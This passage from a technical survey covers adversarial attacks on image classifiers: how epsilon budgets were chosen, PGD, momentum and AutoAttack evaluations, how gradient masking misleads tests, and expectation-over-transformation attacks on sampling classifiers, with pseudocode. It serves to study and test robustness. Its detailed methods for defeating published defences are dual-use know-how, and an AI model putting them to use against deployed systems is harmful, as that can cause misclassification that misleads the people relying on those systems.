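The earliest argument for a particular ε was based on the precision of cameras and image files. Digital images often use 8 bits per value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if the classes are well separated, a classifier should treat two images the same when every value differs by less than that. They illustrated FGSM on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest 8-bit step after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixels to real numbers. That step is 0.0039 on a 0–1 scale, so GoogLeNet's inputs must have covered a range about 1.8 wide. Their ε of 0.007 is therefore about 1/255 on a 0–1 scale, although it is easy to misread as nearly 2/255.

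The precision argument supports only very small budgets, because an 8-bit file can record a change of one full unit. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the MNIST budget of 0.25 differently. MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so they inferred that a classifier should handle perturbations within a range of width 0.5. At ε = 0.25, a black pixel can rise only to 0.25 and a white one can fall only to 0.75, so rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme recovers the digit. The same rounding works for any ε below 0.5, so this argument doesn't explain why 0.25 in particular was chosen.

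After initial tests on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues kept epsilon at or below 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because people would perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks already caused many errors at those values.

The conventional budgets for the two smaller datasets come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In that paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested networks at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, and chose the l-infinity box as a natural notion that others had recently studied. They used the two numbers as experimental settings and reported no measurements of what viewers can see. The numbers spread along with the networks, which Mądry and colleagues published with an open challenge to attack them.

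Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-Based Adversarial Examples*, later gave a practical reason for choosing 0.3. They retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. At 0.3 it reached 98.16% accuracy on clean digits and 91.14% under attack. At 0.4 both figures fell to 11.35%, the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network had evidently learned to classify every image as a 1. The collapse probably reflects a limit of the training procedure or the network, rather than the visible distortion that Sharma and Chen blamed, because rounding each pixel to black or white still recovers most digits at 0.4. Mądry and colleagues had already seen small networks settle on one fixed class when the training attack was too strong for them.

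In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned these conventions into a standard. Their public leaderboard fixes ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these thresholds from earlier literature because the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. This condition is much weaker than requiring the noise to be invisible, since a viewer may notice noise on a picture of a frog and still recognize the frog.

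### Units, standardised pixels and rounding

Besides the 0–255 and 0–1 scales, some networks take inputs from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide as 0–1, so a budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale becomes 16/255.

Many programs also standardise pixels by subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s:

x′ = (x − m) / s.

When pixels are standardised as (x − m)/s, where m is the mean and s the standard deviation, a change of ε in the original pixel becomes ε/s, because the mean cancels when two images are subtracted. CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, so 8/255 = 0.031 becomes about 0.125. If a tester applies 0.031 to the standardised values instead, the attack moves real pixels by only about 2/255, and the network looks far more robust than it is. Programs often use a separate s for each colour, so red, green and blue need slightly different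 values of ε. The limits for black and white also change, from 0 and 1 to (0 − m)/s and (1 − m)/s.

Epsilon values are easy to misread without knowing how the images were preprocessed. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but noted in a footnote that they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 would be 25.5/255, more than three times the present convention. If the preprocessing had only rescaled the pixels, the same ε would correspond to about 0.05, or 13/255, on the 0–1 scale. If it had also mixed neighbouring pixels, as whitening does, no single factor would convert ε to that scale.

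Rounding causes smaller errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the CIFAR-10 budget as 0.031 and equates it with 8/256. On the 8-bit scale 0.031 is 7.9 units, so a pixel changed by the full budget rounds to a change of 8 units, just over the stated limit. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is 76.5 units, so an attacker who must produce an 8-bit file can change a pixel by at most 76. Rounding can also erase part of an attack, since any change below half a unit disappears when the file is saved. Kurakin and colleagues avoided both problems by using whole-number pixel values and a step size of 1.

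### How far the box reaches in l2 distance

The l2 norm of a change is largest when every value moves by the full ε. The sum of squares is then nε², so

largest l2 change = ε√n,

where n is the number of pixel values. Any budget up to half the pixel range allows this maximum, because each value can then move by ε in at least one direction. It grows with the resolution even though ε stays the same:

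| Images | ε (0–1 scale) | Values n | Largest l2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 16/255 | 268,203 | 32.5 |

For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues also keep a leaderboard with an l2 budget of 0.5. The l∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an l2 length of up to 1.74, but neither budget allows every image that the other does. The l2 budget lets an attacker move one value by half the pixel range, sixteen times further than the l∞ budget permits. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the l2 budget allows a change of only 2.3/255 to each. A network can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

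The MNIST row shows how much the direction of a change matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median l2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. A corner of the 0.3 box is nearly as far away, at 8.4. But turning a 3 into an 8 means changing some pixels from black to white, which is outside the box. An image at a corner is still the same digit with a moderate grey pattern over it. A classifier can therefore reasonably be expected to resist every change within the 0.3 box, although resisting every l2 change of 8.4 would be almost hopeless.

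Some authors normalize the l2 distance for the number of values before reporting it. Athalye and colleagues report a root-mean-square figure, so their l2 limits, such as 0.005, look much smaller than those in the table.

### Why half the pixel range is too much

On a 0–1 scale, no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. With ε = 0.5 an attacker can therefore set every value of every image to 0.5 and hand the classifier a solid grey picture each time. The classifier has nothing left to go on. If it answers "cat", it is right only on the pictures of cats, which make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. A classifier that samples at random may give a different answer each time, but its answers can't depend on an original that is no longer there, so its expected accuracy is no better. (In 8-bit files the attacker needs 128/255, a hair more than 0.5, because no whole number lies exactly halfway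 between 0 and 255.)

If accuracy stays well above chance at this budget, the attack has failed to find adversarial images that certainly exist. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a sampling classifier whose accuracy stayed above 10% at ε = 0.5.

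The grey picture is an extreme case of a general limit. If two images with different labels are an l-infinity distance d apart, an attack with ε = d/2 can turn both into their midpoint, so no classifier can be right about both. Low-contrast pictures can be turned solid grey well below ε = 0.5. If a picture's values all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, ε = 0.2 is enough. Carlini and colleagues observe that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. This difference helps explain why the conventional ε for MNIST is almost ten times as large as the one for CIFAR-10.

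### Reading a curve of accuracy against epsilon

Researchers also plot robust accuracy over a range of ε, because a single budget gives only one point. The curve starts at ε = 0 with the ordinary accuracy on unaltered images. The true curve can only stay level or fall as ε grows, since each larger box contains every adversarial example in the smaller ones. It must reach chance by ε = 0.5.

A measured curve that breaks these rules shows that the attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues list two of the symptoms: a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate, or the success rate stays below 100% even with no limit on the budget. The nearly flat accuracy under FGSM on ImageNet in 2016 was an example of the first symptom. A plot that ends at 8/255 can miss the second, so Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every image.

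*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of 15 attacks and 16 defences, uses a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. These values give the entire curve without running the attack at every ε. Suppose a classifier gets nine of ten test images right, and the smallest successful budgets for those nine are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Accuracy is 90% with no attack, 50% at ε = 4, 30% at ε = 8 and 10% at ε = 16. The binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack but not always of a real one. In the two-pixel example, FGSM became weaker once its step was too long.

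Two models' accuracy curves can cross as ε changes, so the choice of ε can decide which model looks better. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks at budgets other than the one used in training. Accuracy at smaller budgets was as good as at the training budget or better, but on MNIST it fell sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3. A test at exactly 0.3 misses that drop. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluation should be based on the whole curve, and proposes estimating it with attacks that look for the smallest successful change. The result is still only an estimate, because a better attack might find an even smaller change.

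### Does the box measure what people notice?

Sharma and Chen argued in 2017 that l-infinity distance is a poor measure of visible change. They made adversarial images on three undefended networks and tested them on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They compared an iterated signed attack with a random start to an elastic-net attack, which penalises the l1 norm of the change and so concentrates it on fewer pixels. In the untargeted tests, the signed attack succeeded on 99.9% of digits with ε = 0.8 and an average l1 change of 270.5. The elastic-net attack succeeded on 94.5% with an average l1 change of 34.3. It moved some pixels by almost the whole range from black to white, so its changes were larger in the l-infinity norm, but Sharma and Chen found that its images looked much cleaner. They also found the noise from the signed attack plainly visible at ε = 0.3, which officially counts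 as a small budget.

They based their visual comparison on example pictures that they judged themselves. Two studies tested viewers. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected those of 4/255 and 8/255 fairly often. They conclude that robustness at low ε deserves more weight than it usually gets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a three-choice test on photographs of faces. Viewers answered correctly 35% of the time at 4/255, 61% at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The noise came from an attack designed to stop image generators from imitating a person, so the exact rates may not apply to iterated FGSM. Still, if 8/255 counts as small,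 the results contradict the claim by Athalye and colleagues that images with a small l-infinity distortion look identical.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares attacks at 8/255 with everyday edits using LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features. A higher score means a bigger perceived difference. The attacked images averaged 0.067, while cropping two pixels and resizing the picture gave 0.074, and saving it as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. The crop shifts edges and can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the epsilon budget excludes it even though it looks about as mild as the attack.

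Such results suggest replacing the box with a perceptual budget. *DASH* (2025) does this by combining several norm-bounded attacks and judging the outcome by LPIPS and similar scores. But *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) points out that LPIPS and other learned metrics are themselves open to adversarial attack. An attacker could look for images that the metric wrongly rates as close to the original, and the budget would then no longer limit perceptible change.

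A budget can also combine norms. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) adds a cap on the change to each pixel value to an l1 budget of 2 or 4 for standard CIFAR-10 models. A cap of 8/255 alone would allow an l1 change of up to 96, so the combined budget rules out both large changes to a few pixels and a change of 8/255 to every pixel value.

Carlini and colleagues defend the epsilon box but concede that norm-bounded attacks are a highly limited model of real threats, since a real attacker may rotate the picture or alter it openly. They value the box because it is precise. Anyone can check whether an image lies inside it, so a single misclassified image can refute a claim of robustness. They also say that a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Croce and colleagues likewise describe robustness to small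 norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

This justification requires only that the correct label stay the same throughout the box, not that the changes be invisible, so the viewer studies do not refute it. The requirement is plausibly met for most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, but it is not met for any at 0.5. Because the box is precise, it also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, Sharma and Chen's elastic-net images show a limit on the MNIST network's usefulness, but they do not refute the robustness claim made for it, which covered only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

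## Random starts, restarts and attack ensembles, 2017 onward

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues built both their attack and their defence around the search for the most damaging image in the epsilon box. They wrote robust training as a single problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in the box: loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over labelled images. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training.

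### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. Under an l-infinity budget, PGD is iterated FGSM started from a random point in the box, with each pixel drawn uniformly between x − ε and x + ε. The projection clips the image to the budget. Mądry's group also ran more steps than was usual in 2016. In their hardest MNIST tests, they repeated the attack from 20 random starts and counted an image as misclassified if any run succeeded.

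Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images alone, whereas earlier adversarial training had mixed attacked images with clean ones. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights on attacked images because, for smooth functions, the weight gradient at the worst image in the box gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximately worst images, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. The method is slow because each weight update needs eight backward passes instead of one when the attack takes seven steps per batch, as on CIFAR-10.

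Kurakin and colleagues had gained no robustness from training on iterated examples in 2016 and suspected that their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, and the training worked:

| Attack on the trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
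| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

The robustness cost some ordinary accuracy, since the same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with normal training.

On MNIST, 20 starts with 40 steps each reduced accuracy more than one start with 100 steps. If a single run succeeds on an image one time in ten, and the runs are independent, at least one of 20 runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Restarts therefore help most on images where the attack works only occasionally, and don't help on images where every run fails for the same reason.

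Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended far apart in the box but at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. Runs that all stall for the same reason would also end at similar losses, which weakens the evidence for the conjecture.

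### How far the steps can reach

A pixel moves by at most α per step, so N steps can move it by at most Nα. From the original image, each edge of the box is ε away. From a random start, a pixel may begin near one edge when the most damaging value lies at the other, almost 2ε away. To be able to reach every point in the box, an attack therefore needs

Nα ≥ ε from the original image, and Nα ≥ 2ε from a random start.

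Forty steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.4, just enough to cross a box with ε = 0.2. Mądry and colleagues used these settings at ε = 0.3, where the box is 0.6 wide. Suppose a pixel's gradient always points towards the same edge. Starting from a uniformly random value, the pixel reaches that edge with probability Nα/2ε, or two times in three. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Setting, with a random start | Distance covered | Width of the box | Pixels that can reach a given edge |
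|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 67% |
| MNIST, 100 steps of 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 steps of 2/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps of 2/255 | 40/255 | 16/255 | 100% |
| Any ε, 10 steps of ε/10 | ε | 2ε | 50% |

An attack whose steps are too small or too few to reach an edge of the box is weaker, but it can still succeed. Having enough steps to reach the edge does not guarantee success, because a pixel whose gradient changes sign spends some of its steps going back. Making the steps very large also limits the attack. With α = 2ε, every step with a nonzero gradient sends the pixel to one edge or the other, so the attack never searches the interior of the box.

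### Momentum and transfer to unseen models

Mądry and colleagues wanted a reliable white-box test, while *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) addressed how to fool a model whose weights the attacker cannot see. Iterated attacks transferred to other models less well than single-step attacks did. Dong and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which the attack reaches a local maximum of the loss that exists only in the model used to make the image.

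Their momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along its sign:

m ← μ × m + g / ‖g‖₁

A ← A + α × sign(m).

Here g is the current input gradient, A is the altered image, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. With μ = 0 the method is ordinary iterated FGSM. Dividing by the l1 norm stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. Suppose a pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. The ordinary attack reverses the pixel's direction at the third step. With μ = 1 the running totals are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction. Dong and colleagues started from the original image and set α = ε/N, so the N steps can move a pixel by at most ε and clipping to the budget is unnecessary.

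They made adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on that network and on others. The success rates were:

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | An adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

Adding momentum more than doubled the iterated attack's success rate on both undefended unseen networks. The white-box rate was already 100% without it. Dong and colleagues increased transfer further by attacking several networks at once, averaging their logits before computing the loss. They won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference.

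*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive step to eight momentum attacks, including MI-FGSM, and claims that one of the resulting attacks transfers better than any earlier attack of this type.

Transfer attacks are a poor substitute for white-box tests. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy on seven-step PGD images made using the network itself, but 64.2% on images made using an independently trained copy. Its accuracy was 86.0% on images made using a normally trained copy, close to its accuracy without an attack.

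### A defence tested with ten steps

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. One was an ensemble that Pang and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It averages the predictions of several networks trained to spread probability differently from one another over the wrong classes. This was meant to make an image that fools one network less likely to fool the rest.

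The original evaluation used the basic iterative method, PGD and the momentum method, each with ten steps of ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the ensemble seemed more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, although nothing in its training explained why. They also found it odd that PGD did less damage than the basic method, which differs only in lacking a random start. This may be because ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel across only half the allowed range, which is enough to reach either edge from the pixel's original value but not always from a random start.

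Tramèr and colleagues then improved the attack in stages, using the trained CIFAR-10 ensemble at ε = 0.01 on a 0–1 scale:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Followed by a boundary attack | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

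Tripling the step size increased the distance covered from ε to 3ε and removed almost half of the apparent robustness without extra computation. Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, which suggests that single PGD runs had reached their limit. Restarts removed another three points. Unlike PGD, the boundary attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original. This let it find adversarial versions of images on which PGD had stalled.

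The original evaluation included many attacks, but several were nearly the same. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if the basic iterative method, PGD or the momentum method fails, the other two probably will too.

### When the loss stops giving a gradient

More steps and more starts cannot help if the gradient is zero. Write z for the logits and p for the softmax probabilities. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

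−(1 − p_y) × ∇z_y + Σ p_i × ∇z_i,

where y is the true class and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the true class, 1 − p_y and all the p_i are close to zero, so the whole gradient is tiny. In exact arithmetic this would not matter, because a signed step ignores the gradient's size. Computers, however, round very small numbers to zero. If the true logit exceeds every other by 200, each wrong class has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent (about 10⁻⁴⁵). The gradient is then exactly zero, its sign is zero, and the attack does not move.

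In a defence that replaced cross-entropy with a different training loss, Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing all the logits by a constant leaves every predicted label unchanged, so it cannot affect true robustness, yet it lowered the measured accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. When their attack targeted the distances that the model uses to choose a class, instead of cross-entropy, accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

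Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network from the same defence at 8/255. Their best attack using cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, about four points below the 93.52% on unaltered images. An attack using another loss reduced it to 0.00%.

That loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

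DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, or adding 100 to each, does not change the loss, so a defence cannot weaken the attack by scaling its logits. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class overtakes the true one. This is also true of Carlini and Wagner's earlier margin loss, which uses only the numerator, but its value changes with the scale of the logits.

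### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on the tester's choice of settings. The test's first component, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size.

1. It starts with α = 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box in one step.
2. It mixes each new step with a quarter of the previous movement, a mild form of momentum.
3. At fixed checkpoints, which fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100, it reviews its progress.
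4. It halves α if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and α did not change at that checkpoint.
5. After halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

Large early steps explore the box, and smaller later steps refine the best image found. The user sets only the number of steps.

Across 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did, though Auto-PGD also removes the need to find a good step size for each model.

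AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, run separately towards nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks only at the model's output scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

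Square Attack reveals weaknesses in defences that work by making the gradient less informative. One such defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can switch units on or off, so the output jumps and the gradient gives little information about nearby images. At ε = 0.031, FAB found no adversarial images, the two versions of Auto-PGD left 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. Together, the attacks left 18.50% accuracy, compared with the 52.4% reported in the defence's original paper.

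Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original evaluation for 48 of them, and the gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture about PGD was fairly accurate for their own network but failed badly for several others, including one whose accuracy dropped from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

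Papers still report lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with a modified single-step method kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. In the same experiments, a network trained on plain FGSM images at 12/255 scored 80.23% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

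AutoAttack can also miss adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence may fail in its own way. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack. Its results may still be close to the true robustness of well-behaved networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, a separately designed attack, matched AutoAttack on the leading public models but did not substantially improve on it.

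### What iterated attacks do to current models

The RobustBench leaderboard of Croce and colleagues uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its published model list gives these figures for l-infinity attacks:

| Images and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed model, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
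| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed model, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These attacks reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to nearly zero. The best defended CIFAR-10 model is now almost as accurate on clean images as the undefended one, but the attacks still make it misclassify about a fifth of all test images. The ImageNet figures are for half the epsilon budget, so robust accuracy on ImageNet is not directly comparable with that on CIFAR-10.

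In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 entry in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 44.04% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of the progress has come from refining adversarial training, with larger networks and more training images, some made by generative models. The leading entries date from 2023 and 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose. It uses 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, none published after 2024, and still relies on their AutoAttack results at 8/255.

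For the leaderboard, Croce and colleagues accept results from adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack, and list the lowest known accuracy for each model. To keep a standard test meaningful, they admit only models that generally have nonzero input gradients, run no optimisation loop while classifying, and always give the same output for the same image. The last condition excludes any classifier that samples a latent code at test time, so none of these figures applies to such models.

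## How sampling changes the gradient, and the averaging answer of 2017–2018

A classifier that samples a latent code at test time has a different input gradient for each draw. Each gradient is exact for the draw that produced it, but the attacker must fool the classifier on future draws. In 2017 and 2018, researchers settled on averaging the gradient over many draws before each step.

### The gradient through a sampled code

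A VAE computes each coordinate of its code as z = μ(x) + σ(x) × ξ. The random number ξ does not depend on the image, so it counts as a constant when we differentiate with respect to a pixel xᵢ:

∂z/∂xᵢ = ∂μ/∂xᵢ + ξ × ∂σ/∂xᵢ.

By the chain rule, the loss has the input gradient

∂loss/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂loss/∂zⱼ) × (∂μⱼ/∂xᵢ + ξⱼ × ∂σⱼ/∂xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the coordinates of the code. If the VAE is a purifier, ∂loss/∂zⱼ covers the decoder and the classifier behind it. All these derivatives exist whenever the networks themselves are differentiable, so backpropagation works as usual. The gradient of a Gaussian VAE is therefore random, but it is never absent.

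The random draw enters the formula in two places. It multiplies the slope of σ, and it determines the sampled code, which affects the value of ∂loss/∂zⱼ. Because of the second effect, the gradient would stay random even if σ were the same for every image.

Suppose an image has one pixel and its code, z = μ + σξ, has one coordinate. At the current image, μ = 1 and σ = 0.4, their slopes with respect to the pixel are 2 and 0.4, and the loss is (z − 1.05)². A draw of ξ = 0.5 gives z = 1.2 and a gradient of 2 × 0.15 × 2.2 = 0.66, so the attacker brightens the pixel. A draw of ξ = −1 gives z = 0.6 and a gradient of 2 × (−0.45) × 1.6 = −1.44, so the attacker darkens it. The average loss over all draws is (μ − 1.05)² + σ², and its gradient is 2 × (−0.05) × 2 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.12. Brightening the pixel therefore raises the average loss, but a single draw gives a positive gradient only about 45%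 of the time.

### What noise does to a signed step

A signed step moves a pixel by the same distance α regardless of the gradient's size, so when noise flips the sign, the pixel moves the full α in the wrong direction. If the sign is right with probability p, the pixel advances by α(2p − 1) per step on average. At p = 0.54 that is 0.08α, so most of the movement cancels out.

Suppose the gradient at one pixel has mean m and Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. A single draw has the same sign as m with probability Φ(|m|/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and |m|/s is the signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging K independent draws keeps the mean and divides the noise's standard deviation by √K, which raises the probability to Φ(√K × |m|/s).

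Real noise need not be Gaussian. Most codes may land where the classifier is confident and the loss is nearly flat, while a few land near a class boundary, where the loss is steep. As an extreme case, let the gradient be +1 in 90% of draws and −20 in the other 10%. The mean is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the attacker should darken the pixel, but nine draws in ten say to brighten it. The chance of getting the right sign is as follows:

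| Draws averaged (K) | Gaussian noise, signal-to-noise ratio 0.1 | +1 in 90% of draws, −20 in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 10% |
| 10 | 62% | 65% |
| 20 | 67% | 88% |
| 25 | 69% | 73% |
| 100 | 84% | 98% |

With up to 20 draws, one gradient of −20 outweighs all the others. With 25 draws, two such gradients are needed, so the rate drops to 73% before it rises again. For the Gaussian pixel, reaching 95% would take about 271 draws.

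Extra steps can partly replace extra draws. If the Gaussian pixel's average gradient stays the same and no clipping interferes, 100 single-draw steps move it in the right direction overall about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. One step that averages 100 draws uses the same number of gradient computations and moves it in the right direction 84% of the time. For the skewed pixel, extra single-draw steps make the attack worse because they move the pixel steadily towards the wrong edge of the budget, so the attacker has to average the gradients before taking the sign.

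### Expectation over transformation

The averaging method came from attacks on physical objects. Kurakin and colleagues had found in 2016 that printing and photographing an image often undid an iterated attack. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018, first released in 2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues treated the camera as a random function of the image. They looked for one image that the classifier would mislabel under most changes of angle, distance, lighting and noise, and named the method expectation over transformation (EOT).

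"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports an attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target class. Across 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise for each altered picture, Inception v3 chose the target class 96.4% of the time. The paper also describes a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network classified it as a rifle in 82 and correctly in two. These attacks penalised colour differences and had no fixed epsilon budget.

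The classifier itself was deterministic, and all the randomness came from outside it. The same calculation works for randomness inside a model, because it relies only on the identity

∇ₓ E[loss(x, ξ)] = E[∇ₓ loss(x, ξ)].

The gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient of the loss. If ξ had two equally likely values, the average loss would be half the sum of two losses, and its derivative would be half the sum of their derivatives. For a continuous ξ, an integral replaces the sum, and the identity holds under mild conditions on the loss, as long as the distribution of ξ does not depend on x. A VAE in Kingma and Welling's form meets this requirement because ξ always comes from the same standard normal distribution.

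An attacker cannot compute the expectation exactly, but can estimate it from K draws. Iterated FGSM with EOT is then:

```
given: image X, true label y, budget epsilon, step size alpha,
       number of steps N, draws per step K

A = X
repeat N times:
    total = 0
    repeat K times:
        draw a new xi from the standard normal distribution
        total = total + gradient of loss(A, y, xi) with respect to A
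    A = A + alpha * sign(total)
    A = min(X + epsilon, max(X - epsilon, A))   (clip to the budget)
    A = min(1, max(0, A))                       (clip to legal pixel values)
return A
```

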